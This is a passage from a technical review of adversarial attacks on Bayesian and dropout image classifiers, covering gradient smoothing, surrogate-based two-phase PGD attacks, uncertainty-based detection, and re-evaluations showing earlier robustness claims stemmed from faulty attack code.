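Smoothing lowered robust accuracy in every case, but by varying amounts. With 100 attack steps, it lowered the accuracy of Learn2Perturb and SE-SNN by only about two percentage points or less. Ten smoothed steps were also much weaker against these two than 100 ordinary steps, even though they take 2,560 gradients per image, compared with 1,600 for the ordinary steps at 16 draws per step. It therefore makes sense to increase the number of steps before adding smoothing.

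Smoothing addresses a rugged loss, which is a different problem from exact cancellation or saturation. In the earlier example of two draws with opposite slopes, the loss of the mean prediction is symmetric around the data manifold, so its smoothed version also has zero slope there. If a network is saturated at all the nearby points, averaging over them will not restore the gradient either. Eustratiadis and colleagues did not test BNNs trained to estimate uncertainty, so it is unknown how much smoothing would help against those.

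### A surrogate for randomised purification

The gradient through a diffusion-based purifier is often hard to compute, because the defence removes noise over many steps and a gradient through all of them can take too much memory. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* uses a shorter purifier as the surrogate, which removes the noise in three steps with DDIM, a sampling method for diffusion models that can skip most of the usual steps. The surrogate then passes the result to the same ResNet-50 classifier that the target uses.

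This surrogate is still stochastic, so the attack averages the loss over several draws. It takes 40 PGD steps at ε = 4/255, and the resulting examples were tested unchanged on other purifiers. The table shows the success rates for different numbers of draws per step. DiffPure is a widely studied diffusion-based purifier, and the mean filter blurs the image by averaging neighbouring pixels.

| Draws per step | Time per image | No purifier | Mean filter | JPEG compression | DiffPure |
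|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.2 min | 69.0% | 86.6% | 67.4% | 49.0% |
| 5 | 2.3 min | 87.6% | 94.2% | 82.2% | 63.6% |
| 10 | 21.4 min | 89.2% | 95.4% | 84.8% | 67.4% |

Most of the gain comes from the first few draws. Going from one draw to five added 8 to 19 percentage points, and going from five to ten added less than four for each target. DiffPure gained the most from the last five draws, 3.8 points, so five draws may not be enough for an evaluation that focuses on the hardest target.

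The attack needs a suitable surrogate purifier. Ordinary PGD on the classifier alone succeeded on only 6.0% of images against DiffPure, and the defended system already misclassified 4.8% of clean images. Using a mean filter as the surrogate raised the success rate to 7.4%, although the same examples succeeded on every image when the target also used that filter. The researchers suggest that a weak purifier lets the attack rely on changes that a stronger one later removes.

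Adding noise-removal steps to the DDIM surrogate had less effect. The attack's success rate against DiffPure rose from 57.6% with one step to 63.6% with three, but five steps reached only 64.0% and took more than four times as long as three.

All the systems shared one classifier, which probably made transfer easier. The failure of the mean filter shows that a shared classifier is not enough for transfer, but the experiment does not measure how much sharing it helped. This matters little for a white-box evaluation, because the attacker knows the target's classifier and can build the surrogate around it.

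## Two-phase attacks: transfer first, then projected gradient descent

An adversarial example made on a surrogate may fail on the stochastic target model, but it can still be a better starting point for PGD than the original image. A two-phase attack first makes an example on the surrogate, then runs PGD from it on the target, using averaged gradients. Researchers call this starting point a warm start.

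### The algorithm

With x, ε and the step size α as before, the attack runs as follows.

1. Run PGD on the surrogate, starting from x. Call the result x⁰.
2. Start PGD on the target at x⁰.
3. At each step, draw N new posterior samples or dropout masks, compute the gradient of the loss of the mean prediction, and move every pixel by α in the direction of the gradient's sign.
4. Project the image back into the box of radius ε around x.
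5. Repeat steps 3 and 4, and keep the image with the highest loss. Include x and x⁰ among the candidates.
6. Classify that image with a large, new set of draws.

The box in step 4 has to stay centred on the original image. Suppose a pixel has the value 0.50, ε is 0.03, and the first phase moves the pixel to 0.53. A box centred on the new starting point would let the second phase move it to 0.56, a total change of 0.06, which is twice the limit. Feng and colleagues keep the box around the original image, as do Suya, Chi and colleagues (2019) in *Hybrid Batch Attacks*, which uses warm starts against models whose gradients the attacker cannot see.

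PGD with sign steps tends to leave pixels at the edges of the box, so the second phase mostly has to correct the pixels that the first phase moved the wrong way. Each of these must move 2ε to the opposite edge, twice as far as from its original value. If the target's loss were linear and the surrogate's gradient had the correct sign for a share r of the pixels, the average distance per pixel to the best corner of the box would be 2(1 − r)ε from the warm start and ε from the original image, so the warm start would be closer if r were above one half. With the 70% sign agreement found earlier for a posterior-mean network on MNIST, the average distance from the warm start would be 0.6ε.

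The second phase also needs enough steps. With α = ε/10, a pixel crosses the box in 20 steps if every sign is right. If only 62% of the signs are right, as when averaging ten draws at μ/σ = 0.1, it takes about 80 steps on average.

Step 5, which keeps the image with the highest loss, is harder on a stochastic model than on a deterministic one because each loss value is an estimate. If 40 images were equally good and their estimates had independent errors, the best-looking one would appear about 2.2 standard errors better than it is. Comparing all candidates on the same set of draws reduces this problem, and the new draws in step 6 prevent a lucky estimate from counting as a success. The attack in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* also keeps the image with the highest loss, but it runs only on the surrogate and has no second phase.

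The first phase usually adds little to the cost, because a deterministic surrogate needs only one gradient per step.

### Escaping a zero gradient

Take a two-class problem in which one number δ describes the change to the image, with |δ| ≤ 0.6. The model averages two posterior samples, whose margins for the true class are

$$m_1(\delta) = 1 + \delta - 3\delta^2, \qquad m_2(\delta) = 1 - \delta - 3\delta^2$$

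As in the earlier example of two draws with opposite slopes, the gradient of the mean prediction is exactly zero at the original image, so PGD does not move.

Now suppose the surrogate is the first sample alone. Its margin falls as δ decreases, so one step of size 0.2 leads to δ = −0.2. The slopes there are 2.2 and 0.2, so both margins fall as δ decreases further, and following the averaged gradient produces an adversarial example in two more steps.

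| δ | First margin | Second margin | Mean probability of the true class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| −0.2 | 0.68 | 1.08 | 0.71 |
| −0.4 | 0.12 | 0.92 | 0.62 |
| −0.6 | −0.68 | 0.52 | 0.48 |

The mean margin, 1 − 3δ², turns negative just past δ = −0.58, and the mean probability falls below 0.5 at the same point. An attack on the first sample that stopped as soon as it succeeded would end near δ = −0.43, where the mean probability is still 0.60. Transfer alone would then fail, and the second phase would have to finish the attack.

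A random start would work here too, but not in a wide saturated region. Suppose an image has 784 pixels and every draw has the margin

$$m = 90 - 100u$$

where u is the average distance that the pixels have moved in their harmful directions, as a fraction of ε. The model makes a mistake once u exceeds 0.9. If the network has a single output, single precision rounds the gradient to zero at margins above about 17, so PGD cannot move until u exceeds 0.73.

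A random start changes each pixel by a uniformly random amount between −ε and ε. The harmful and harmless changes nearly balance, so u has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of only 0.02. Reaching 0.73 would take a deviation 35 times that large, so no practical number of restarts would help. An unsaturated surrogate that gets 90% of the signs right brings u to 0.8 and the margin to 10, where PGD has a usable gradient again. With a surrogate that gets only 80% right, u reaches 0.6 and the second phase stalls at a margin of 30. Rescaling the logits would also solve the problem, without a surrogate.

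A warm start might also help against cancellation, because the theorem covers only points on the data manifold and a transferred example is normally off it. This is an inference from the theorem's conditions that none of the experiments described here tests. A random start also leaves the manifold. For this purpose, a single posterior sample is a better surrogate than the posterior-mean network, which may have zero gradient in the directions where the sampled gradients cancel.

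### The claim that dropout detects adversarial examples

Feng and colleagues designed their two-phase attack to test a detector. Smith and Gal (2018) proposed using a dropout network's uncertainty to detect adversarial examples in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*. They reasoned that such images lie off the data manifold, where a Bayesian model should be uncertain because it has seen no similar data.

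They compared two measures of uncertainty. The entropy H of a set of class probabilities is −Σ p log p, which is zero for a certain prediction and largest when all classes are equally likely. Total uncertainty is the entropy of the mean prediction p̄. Epistemic uncertainty, the part due to limited knowledge of the right weights, is the mutual information between the label and the weights:

$$I = H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} H(p_t)$$

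where p_t is the prediction under mask t. If two masks both give a cat a probability of 0.5, the total uncertainty is 0.69 and the mutual information is zero, because the masks agree that the image is ambiguous. If they give probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, the total uncertainty is the same but the mutual information is 0.64.

Entropy is never negative, so mutual information cannot exceed total uncertainty. An attacker who makes the mean prediction very confident therefore defeats both measures. Smith and Gal pointed this out and added that attacks on the label tend to lower the entropy as a side effect.

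Attackers had already defeated a similar detector. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) tested one that flags an image when a dropout network's outputs vary too much between masks. On MNIST, the detector caught 96% of the examples from two older attacks, with a false alarm rate below 1%. An attack designed to produce nearly identical outputs under every mask fooled it 98% of the time.

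Smith and Gal used larger images, from a dataset of cats and dogs. They took a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, kept its earlier layers deterministic, and replaced its last layer with dropout followed by a new two-class layer. The network made 20 passes per prediction. They tested whether the detector could separate adversarial examples from a mixture of clean images and images with random noise.

The table shows the results for a maximum change of 5 on the 0–255 pixel scale. AUC is the probability that a random adversarial example gets a higher uncertainty than a random image from the mixture, so guessing gives 0.5. The basic iterative method is a form of PGD, and the momentum method also carries part of each step's direction over to the next.

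| Attack | AUC, total uncertainty | AUC, mutual information | Label changed, dropout off | Label changed, dropout on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient | 0.43 | 0.56 | 52% | 56% |
| Basic iterative | 0.07 | 0.73 | 76% | 90% |
| Momentum iterative | 0.05 | 0.66 | 74% | 92% |

The network's total uncertainty was lower for most adversarial examples than for ordinary images. Only mutual information seemed useful for detecting the attacks. Smith and Gal concluded that dropout networks are harder to attack than deterministic ones, though they did not claim that dropout alone was a convincing defence. Their table does not support this conclusion, since all three attacks changed the label more often with dropout on.

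### What the re-examination found

Feng and colleagues found two errors in the code that reinforced each other. The first involved batch normalisation, which rescales a layer's activations. In training it uses the mean and spread of the current batch of images, but at test time it should use stored values. The code left these layers in training mode and evaluated clean, noisy and adversarial images separately. Each image's uncertainty therefore depended on the other images in its group, so the detector could rely on differences between the groups' statistics. The fix is to keep dropout on but freeze the normalisation layers.

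The second error affected the noisy images. The code had centred the 0–255 pixel values around zero, but after adding the noise it clipped them to between 0 and 1. A pixel 80 levels brighter than average became 1, and one 70 levels darker became 0. The images lost almost all their contrast, so the network barely distinguished them and gave them very low epistemic uncertainty.

This made detection look easier than it was. Suppose that half of the non-adversarial images are noisy, and that the clipping gives all of them a lower uncertainty than any adversarial example. Even if the detector can only guess when comparing adversarial examples with clean images, its AUC is

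$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.5) = 0.75$$

That is slightly higher than the best value in the table. An AUC of 0.73 is poor evidence of detection when the comparison images have this fault, although the calculation does not prove that the detector was only guessing. The attack code also applied the softmax twice.

After correcting these errors, Feng and colleagues measured selective accuracy, which is the model's accuracy on the images left after it rejects those it is most uncertain about. If uncertainty identifies adversarial examples, accuracy should rise as the model rejects more images. Accuracy stayed flat or fell, so detection was no better than guessing and sometimes worse. Mutual information had no advantage over total uncertainty.

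### TransferPGD+

Ordinary PGD already defeated the corrected detector. Ten steps of PGD against accuracy made it reject more clean images than adversarial ones, and 40 steps made this worse. But Feng and colleagues noticed that the gradients shrank somewhat during the 40-step attack, so they designed a stronger attack called TransferPGD+.

TransferPGD+ first attacks a surrogate, which is the same network with dropout off. The paper does not give the number of steps in this phase. The attack then takes 40 PGD steps on the dropout network, using ten masks per step and keeping every pixel within 10/255 of its original value. These steps are meant to lower the uncertainty, whereas step 3 of the algorithm above raises the loss. The attack reduced the network's accuracy to 2% and evaded the detector.

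The second phase probably contributed little to that 2%. With two classes, total uncertainty is highest when the mean probability is 0.5, so lowering the uncertainty pushes the probability away from 0.5. If the first phase has reduced the true class's probability to 0.3, the second phase pushes it towards zero, but if the first phase has reduced it only to 0.7, the second pushes it back towards one. The second phase therefore makes successful transfers more confident but does not normally make failed ones succeed, so most of the loss of accuracy must come from the attack on the surrogate.

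This reading is somewhat uncertain. Feng and colleagues introduce TransferPGD+ as a transfer attack followed by PGD+, which begins with steps against accuracy, but their detailed description mentions only steps against uncertainty after the transfer. If they also ran the steps against accuracy, these could have made some failed transfers succeed.

The attack uses the model's own prediction as the label, so it does not need the true label. With two classes, a successful attack on an image that the model originally misclassified makes the model classify it correctly. Some of the remaining 2% may be such images.

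This network was also a favourable case for transfer. Its only dropout layer comes just before the last linear layer, so the surrogate's margin exactly equals the average margin over dropout masks. An attack may transfer less well to a network with dropout throughout.

### PGD+ changes the objective

PGD+ attacks in two stages without using a surrogate. It takes 40 steps to make the BNN's prediction wrong, then 40 more to reduce the BNN's uncertainty about that wrong prediction. Any benefit over PGD therefore can't show whether a surrogate helps.

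Feng and colleagues tested PGD+ on four kinds of BNN. One of them, function-space variational inference, approximates a distribution over the functions that a network can compute, rather than over its weights. Half of the test images were clean and half were adversarial. They measured average selective accuracy, which is the mean of the selective accuracies at rejection rates from 0% to 99%.

If the model is right on all clean images and wrong on all adversarial ones, a detector that guesses scores 50%. Feng and colleagues treat the curves of the best and worst detectors as straight lines, which gives averages of 87.5% and 12.5%. But if the model rejects a share r of the images, up to one half, its exact accuracy on the rest is

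$$A_{\text{best}}(r) = \frac{0.5}{1-r}, \qquad A_{\text{worst}}(r) = \frac{0.5-r}{1-r}$$

The averages are then about 85% and 15%. A score near 15% therefore means the attack has almost completely reversed the detector, so that it rejects nearly all the clean images first.

The table gives the average selective accuracy in per cent. The CIFAR-10 networks are ResNet-18s, and the others are small convolutional networks.

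| Method | MNIST, PGD | MNIST, PGD+ | Fashion-MNIST, PGD | Fashion-MNIST, PGD+ | CIFAR-10, PGD | CIFAR-10, PGD+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 63.2 | 60.2 | 47.7 | 41.3 | – | – |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 24.6 | 27.3 | 31.9 | 28.9 | 22.9 | 19.7 |
| Mean-field variational inference | 35.3 | 20.3 | 30.7 | 24.9 | 19.8 | 19.9 |
| Function-space variational inference | 38.8 | 17.5 | 30.9 | 24.2 | 20.8 | 20.1 |

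Although PGD did not target uncertainty, it brought the score below 50% in every case except HMC on MNIST. PGD+ lowered it further in nine of the eleven comparisons. The largest drop was from 38.8% to 17.5%, for function-space variational inference on MNIST. For dropout on MNIST, the score rose from 24.6% to 27.3%, but this may be noise, given the reported spreads of 1.2 and 1.8 points.

Feng and colleagues write that all methods fail and come close to the minimum. That overstates the result for HMC, which scored 60.2% on MNIST under PGD+ and so still detected adversarial examples better than chance. The attack made the HMC network misclassify nearly every image, but not always confidently.

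The researchers also attacked the use of uncertainty to recognise images from a different dataset. They mixed ordinary test images with unfamiliar ones, such as clothing for a network trained on digits, and used PGD only to lower the network's uncertainty about the unfamiliar images. For the MNIST networks, average selective accuracy fell from about 84% to between 15% and 20% for dropout and the two variational methods, and to 47% for HMC. For the CIFAR-10 networks, tested with photographs of house numbers, it fell from about 79% to 15%. These attacks need no true label, because none of the network's classes is correct for an unfamiliar image.

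PGD+ takes 80 steps in total, twice as many as the PGD attack in the table. Feng and colleagues report that PGD+ was also stronger than 80-step attacks on accuracy alone or on a weighted sum of accuracy and uncertainty, but they give no figures.

Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025), in *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness*, compare attacks with equal numbers of steps. They trained a BNN on MNIST by variational inference and limited the change to each image to a Euclidean length of 2. Fifty steps of PGD reduced accuracy from 96% to 6%. Their version of PGD+, with 25 steps against accuracy and 25 on entropy, left accuracy at 53%.

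That result does not contradict Feng and colleagues, because the entropy stage of Arce and colleagues works in the opposite direction. Raising the entropy can push a misclassified image back towards the decision boundary and undo the first stage. In two regression problems, where the model predicts a number, the same combination was stronger than PGD. For wine quality, it raised the typical error from 0.75 to 22.5, while PGD raised it to 15.2. The second objective therefore has to suit both the task and the measure of success, and an attack on uncertainty is a poor substitute for PGD if robust accuracy is the only measure.

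### Do warm starts help?

None of these experiments isolates the effect of a warm start on a stochastic model. TransferPGD+ differs from the 40-step PGD attack in starting point, objective and total number of steps, and Feng and colleagues do not report the same corrected network's accuracy under PGD. A controlled comparison would run the same second phase from the original image, from a random point and from the transferred example, with the same total number of gradient computations.

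Suya and colleagues come closest to such a comparison, but with deterministic targets. Their attacker sees only the target's output probabilities and must estimate gradients by querying it. The first phase runs 100 PGD steps on several local networks at once. If the result fails on the target, a query-based attack continues from it. They compare this with an attack that starts from the original image and has the same query limit.

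The table shows the average number of queries per success for one such attack, AutoZOOM. It excludes examples that transferred directly, so it measures only the value of a failed transfer as a starting point. All the surrogates were ordinary networks.

| Target | From the original image | From the failed transfer |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 3,248 | 770 |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 2,143 | 781 |
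| ImageNet, ordinary | 45,166 | 31,174 |
| MNIST, adversarially trained | 83,042 | 83,806 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarially trained | 3,117 | 2,997 |

On ordinary targets, the warm start cut queries by 31% to 76%. On ImageNet, only 3.4% of the examples transferred directly, but the ones that failed were still useful starting points. The gradients of the local and target networks were almost perpendicular, so a local network can lead to a good starting point even if its gradient at any one image poorly approximates the target's.

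The saving almost disappeared on adversarially trained targets, because the surrogates had different weaknesses. Using adversarially trained surrogates on CIFAR-10 raised the overall saving, including direct transfers, from 3.8% to 20.5%, and raised the share of images for which the warm start was better than the original image from 73% to 96%. With ordinary surrogates, the warm start was therefore worse for about 270 images in 1,000, so it makes sense to also run the second phase from the original image and from random points, and to count an image as robust only if every run fails.

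These findings may partly carry over to stochastic models. An attacker who estimates gradients from queries works with noisy directions, as does one who averages gradients over a few random draws, and a closer starting point leaves either attacker less distance to cover. But a deterministic target has no random draws whose gradients could cancel.

*Composite Adversarial Attacks* (Mao, Chen et al., 2020) extends warm starts to longer sequences, in which each attack begins with the previous one's output. A genetic algorithm searches for the best sequence from 32 basic attacks. The sequences it found beat ten leading attacks when tested on 11 defences. Because the search also chooses the attacks and their settings, the result does not show how much the warm starts contributed.

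A surrogate can also guide every step of the attack. Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2022), in *Guidance Through Surrogate*, argue that transferred examples are weak because they contain noise specific to the surrogate's weights. Their attack uses the target at every step too. It rescales the target's logits using the surrogate's, and pushes them towards the surrogate's logits on the altered image and away from the target's own logits on the clean image.

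On a CIFAR-100 defence with uninformative gradients, 100 steps of PGD left 42.0% robust accuracy, while ten guided steps left 2.2%. The two attacks gave similar results on an adversarially trained network with informative gradients. Naseer and colleagues also used their attack as the starting point for Square, a query-based attack. On the CIFAR-100 defence, Square alone left 24.7% after 5,000 queries. Ten guided steps followed by 1,000 queries left 1.0%, only slightly below the 2.2% from the guided steps alone. The Square phase helped more on a CIFAR-10 version of the defence, where it lowered robust accuracy from 47.0% to 41.2%.

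One of Naseer and colleagues' experiments used a stochastic model, which adds random noise to the image at every prediction. Square and another attack, FAB, largely failed on their own because the noise disrupted their search for a useful direction, but both broke the model quickly when guided by the surrogate. Naseer and colleagues did not compare the guided attacks with PGD that averages over the noise, so any advantage over a well-run EOT attack is unknown.

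## What re-evaluation found for Bayesian and dropout networks

The first claims that Bayesian methods help against adversarial examples were about uncertainty, and most relied on dropout. Carbone and colleagues cite Li and Gal's *Dropout Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks with Alpha-divergences* (2017) among the early methods that use uncertainty to detect adversarial examples. Rawat and colleagues made a similar claim for four Bayesian methods, also in 2017, but Feng and colleagues point out that Rawat's group tested only the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) on MNIST. From 2020, researchers also claimed that BNNs keep their accuracy under attack.

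### The reported accuracies

Carbone and colleagues attacked BNNs trained with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) and with variational inference. They used 500 test images, ε = 0.1, 15 PGD steps and gradients averaged over 250 posterior samples. For comparison, they also changed every pixel by ε in a random direction. The table shows the remaining accuracy.

| Network | Random changes | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
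| MNIST, HMC | 85.0% | 96.0% | 97.0% |
| MNIST, variational | 95.6% | 93.6% | 93.8% |
| Fashion-MNIST, HMC | 81.2% | 84.8% | 82.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST, variational | 74.4% | 83.4% | 91.6% |

In three of the four cases, random changes did more damage than either gradient attack. Carbone and colleagues concluded that vanishing gradients had made the attacks ineffective, and they claimed robustness only to gradient-based attacks. But in their table, random changes within the same limit left the HMC network with 85.0% accuracy on MNIST, so its true robust accuracy is at most about 85%, not 97.0%. For the variational network on Fashion-MNIST, it is at most about 74%.

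Three of the PGD results are also close to the accuracy on unaltered images. That accuracy was about 95% on MNIST for the networks whose gradients the paper measured, and 92% on Fashion-MNIST for the variational one. If these are the networks in the table, PGD hardly lowered their accuracy in these three cases, which gradients of exactly zero would explain.

Bortolussi and colleagues published new results for networks with one hidden layer of 512 neurons. They again used 15 PGD steps, but averaged gradients over 50 posterior samples, with ε = 0.1 on MNIST and 0.05 on Fashion-MNIST. They also included a network trained in the ordinary way.

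| Network | Clean | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, HMC | 91.4% | 87.6% | 86.4% |
| MNIST, variational | 97.4% | 62.3% | 50.8% |
| MNIST, ordinary | 98.4% | 37.6% | 33.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST, HMC | 82.8% | 66.1% | 63.9% |
| Fashion-MNIST, variational | 86.2% | 62.2% | 58.1% |
| Fashion-MNIST, ordinary | 89.1% | 51.0% | 41.0% |

These results are more plausible, since PGD is stronger than FGSM in every row. They are also much less favourable to variational inference. On MNIST, accuracy under PGD was 50.8%, compared with 93.8% in the 2020 paper at the same ε and number of steps, although the networks differ. The HMC network still lost only 5 percentage points of accuracy under PGD, against 65 for the ordinary network.

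Part of that difference may be real. The HMC network was 7 points less accurate on clean images, and a network that fits the data less closely can also be less sensitive to small changes. Blaas and Roberts (2021) found this trade-off in variational BNNs, where a narrow prior made the network smoother and more robust but worse at fitting the data. However, the attack formula in the paper still averages the loss gradients of separate samples. The table also has no random attack, so readers cannot repeat the comparison that exposed the problem in the 2020 results.

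### Corrected attacks on the same code

Feng and colleagues repeated the attacks after correcting the three errors in the published code: averaged loss gradients, a double softmax, and logits so large that many gradients were zero.

| MNIST network | PGD, reported | FGSM, re-evaluated | PGD, re-evaluated |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 97.0% | 11.62% | 2.19% |
| Variational | 93.8% | 51.45% | 0.07% |

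The re-evaluated networks performed well on clean inputs, with accuracies of 95.89% and 97.35%. The reported and re-evaluated figures are not directly comparable because the attack settings differed. The reported figures are from the 2020 paper, which used ε = 0.1 and 15 steps, while Feng and colleagues used 40 steps, and their appendix gives ε = 0.3. They attribute the reported figures to the 2022 paper as well, but the table in that paper's revised version has the lower values given above.

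A larger ε allows many images that a smaller one excludes, so a network could have a robust accuracy of 85% at ε = 0.1 and 2% at ε = 0.3. The drop from 97.0% to 2.19% therefore reflects both the corrections and the much larger ε. The re-evaluation shows that these BNNs fail at the usual MNIST limit, but it doesn't show how robust they were at the original one.

A re-test of another defence gives a fairer comparison. In *Robust Bayesian Neural Networks by Spectral Expectation Bound Regularization* (2021), Zhang and colleagues added a training penalty to make BNNs more robust. Their attack code used the gradient of one random network and a step size of at least 10,000. Feng and colleagues trained the regularised BNN on MNIST with the published code, then ran the original and corrected attacks with the same ε and 15 PGD steps each.

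| ε | Attack | Original code | Corrected code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.16 | FGSM | 44.23% | 24.04% |
| 0.16 | PGD | 11.38% | 4.22% |
| 0.3 | FGSM | 25.30% | 8.63% |
| 0.3 | PGD | 3.64% | 0.04% |

Here the corrections alone cut robust accuracy under PGD by more than half at ε = 0.16 and to almost zero at ε = 0.3. Even the faulty PGD attack had fooled the network on most images, so the errors made a weak result look somewhat better. The re-test shows that the regularised network is not robust, but it has no figures for a BNN without the penalty, so it can't show whether the penalty helped.

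Feng and colleagues also found the double softmax and averaged gradients in the code for a 2021 paper by Wicker and colleagues on BNNs with certified robustness. Three of its authors also worked on the 2020 and 2022 papers. With these errors, an HMC network kept 40% accuracy on Fashion-MNIST at ε = 0.1. Feng and colleagues expect the corrected value to be around 6%, but do not report measuring it on the same network.

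### A benchmark of four inference methods

The re-evaluation leaves open whether better-trained BNNs would do better. Feng and colleagues therefore trained their own, using the same four methods and the same types of network as in their tests of PGD+. HMC would have required too much computation for CIFAR-10. They also tested ResNet-18s on the two simpler datasets.

The attack was ordinary PGD on the loss of the mean prediction. It ran for 40 steps with 10 posterior samples per step, and scoring used 100 samples. The perturbation limits were ε = 0.3 for MNIST, 0.1 for Fashion-MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10. The table compares accuracy after PGD with the error rate on clean images.

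| Method | MNIST, clean error | MNIST, PGD | Fashion-MNIST, clean error | Fashion-MNIST, PGD | CIFAR-10, clean error | CIFAR-10, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 0.74% | 0.57% | 7.67% | 6.73% | – | – |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.61% | 0.52% | 6.96% | 5.37% | 5.88% | 4.23% |
| Mean-field variational | 0.79% | 0.64% | 7.42% | 5.50% | 5.25% | 5.25% |
| Function-space variational | 0.73% | 0.60% | 7.42% | 5.45% | 6.52% | 5.18% |
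| Ordinary training | 0.66% | 1.10% | 7.73% | 8.02% | 6.54% | 4.74% |

None of the BNNs was meaningfully more robust than the ordinary network. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under PGD was 4.23% for the dropout network and 4.74% for the ordinary network. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, the ordinary network kept slightly more accuracy than any of the BNNs.

The few per cent of accuracy that remained may not be robustness. In almost every case it is close to the clean error rate, as one would expect if PGD, like PGD+, used the model's predicted label and so corrected some of the model's mistakes. Images that the model misclassifies before any attack cannot count as robust, so the true robust accuracies are probably even closer to zero.

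FGSM, which takes a single gradient step, made all three BNNs look more robust than the ordinary network. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under FGSM was 43.85% for function-space variational inference, 37.17% for mean-field variational inference, 26.45% for dropout and 23.95% for ordinary training. Forty steps of PGD removed the difference. This is another reason to doubt the comparison of more than 1,000 networks in the 2020 and 2022 papers, which measured robustness with FGSM.

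The dropout result applies to a fairly small amount of randomness, since Feng and colleagues put dropout after every activation function but switched off only 10% of the units. A higher rate would make the gradients noisier, so the attacker might need more than 10 draws per step. Däubener and Fischer's earlier results suggest that more dropout doesn't make a network safe. Their attacks halved the accuracy of networks with dropout probabilities of 0.3 and 0.6, though with a different limit on how much the attack could change the input.

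At such large ε, nearly any network without special training fails, so the benchmark cannot reveal modest differences. Feng and colleagues also tested smaller values while varying the prior, learning rate, weight decay and length of training. Robust accuracy depended heavily on these settings and on the random seed, and BNNs had no marked advantage over ordinary networks. A comparison between one BNN and one ordinary network at a small ε, like those in the 2022 table, may therefore partly reflect how each was trained.

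Blaas reached a similar conclusion in a 2021 doctoral thesis. It compared an HMC network with a deterministic one on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and found no difference in robustness. According to Feng and colleagues, this was the first negative evidence in the literature. Ordinary PGD also broke the variational BNN that Arce and colleagues attacked in 2025.

### Whether these networks needed a two-phase attack

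Plain PGD broke every BNN in the benchmark once it used the right loss and had usable gradients. A warm start from a surrogate could hardly have lowered the accuracies further. The high accuracies in the earlier papers therefore don't show that BNNs require a two-phase attack, because those evaluations had simpler faults.

The benchmark does not show that a second phase is useless either. Feng and colleagues built TransferPGD+ for a dropout network whose gradients had shrunk during the attack, and they report no such problem for the networks here. A large ε also makes the search easier, since PGD has many more adversarial examples to find. Starting points might matter more at ε = 0.1 on MNIST, the setting of the original claims, but the re-evaluation did not test this.

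### Attacks without the BNN's gradient

If BNNs only appeared robust because their gradients were uninformative, attacks that avoid those gradients should do better. Two of the researchers behind the 2020 and 2022 papers helped to test this. Yuan, Wicker and Laurenti (2021), in *Gradient-Free Adversarial Attacks for Bayesian Neural Networks*, compared PGD with three alternatives:

- **Zeroth-order optimisation (ZOO)**, the query-based attack that the 2022 paper also tested, uses an estimated gradient in an ordinary gradient attack.
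- **A learned surrogate** is an ordinary network trained to reproduce the BNN's mean predictions on the training images. The attacker runs a gradient attack on this network and transfers the result.
- **A genetic algorithm** starts with many random changes inside the allowed box. It keeps those that raise the BNN's loss most, combines them, randomly alters some of the results, and repeats the process.

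The researchers trained networks with five approximate inference methods and tested each on 500 images, with ε = 0.1 on MNIST and 0.05 on Fashion-MNIST. PGD took five steps with one restart.

HMC networks on MNIST kept about 95% accuracy under PGD. The genetic algorithm found adversarial examples for up to 40% of the images that the networks still classified correctly after PGD. At 40%, accuracy would fall to about 57%. The learned surrogate was considerably more effective than PGD but less effective than the genetic algorithm. ZOO was about as effective as PGD.

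These results use the same ε as the original MNIST claims, so they fill part of the gap left by the re-evaluation at ε = 0.3. They show that PGD had missed many adversarial examples for HMC networks. The surrogate's success is especially relevant to two-phase attacks because it shows that attacking a deterministic network can lead to adversarial examples that an attack using the BNN's own gradient misses.

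The comparison does not show how a corrected PGD attack would have performed. Yuan and colleagues' PGD attack took only five steps, and they describe it as estimating the expected loss gradient, which is the average that Feng and colleagues advise against. Forty steps on the loss of the mean, with rescaled logits, might have found the same examples without a surrogate or a genetic algorithm.

On Fashion-MNIST, the genetic algorithm again beat PGD against HMC networks, by up to 30%. For the other inference methods, PGD was the strongest attack and the genetic algorithm came close. Avoiding the gradient therefore helped most against HMC, which samples the posterior most accurately. Yuan and colleagues interpret this as supporting the cancellation theory, because a cruder approximation of the posterior should leave a more informative gradient. On MNIST, networks trained with SWAG, which fits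 a normal distribution to weights collected during ordinary training, fell to about 10% under PGD.

Cancellation and saturation are both possible explanations. The experiments of Gubri and colleagues point to saturation for BNNs on MNIST, where most individual gradients had vanished before averaging. A genetic algorithm can work in either case because it compares predictions at some distance from the original image. ZOO performs poorly in both cases because it evaluates only nearby inputs.

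Bortolussi and colleagues used ZOO as the gradient-free test in their 2022 paper because it had worked on networks with obfuscated gradients. They found that HMC networks resisted it best, followed by variational networks and then ordinary ones. But in the study by Yuan and colleagues, ZOO was the weakest of the three alternatives against HMC networks on MNIST, so the genetic algorithm would have been a more demanding test.

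Some evidence does support the defenders. Yuan and colleagues note that even under the genetic algorithm, HMC networks kept more accuracy than researchers usually report for ordinary networks. But that comparison relies on results from other papers, and because a search can miss adversarial examples that exist, the measured accuracy is only an upper bound on robust accuracy.

### How far the HMC results reach

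Feng and colleagues do not dispute the cancellation theorem, which concerns the exact posterior of an infinitely wide network. Their HMC network had about 100,000 parameters, compared with about 1.8 million in the 2020 experiments. They describe the robustness of larger HMC networks as an open question.

The quality of the samples also matters. HMC generates each new sample by following a simulated path whose length is the number of steps times the step size. Feng and colleagues describe paths of 20 steps of size 0.001, which gives a length of 0.02. They discarded the first 100 samples and kept the next 100. For the HMC network in their table of attacks, Bortolussi and colleagues list 250 samples and 20 steps of size 0.025, which gives a length of 0.5.

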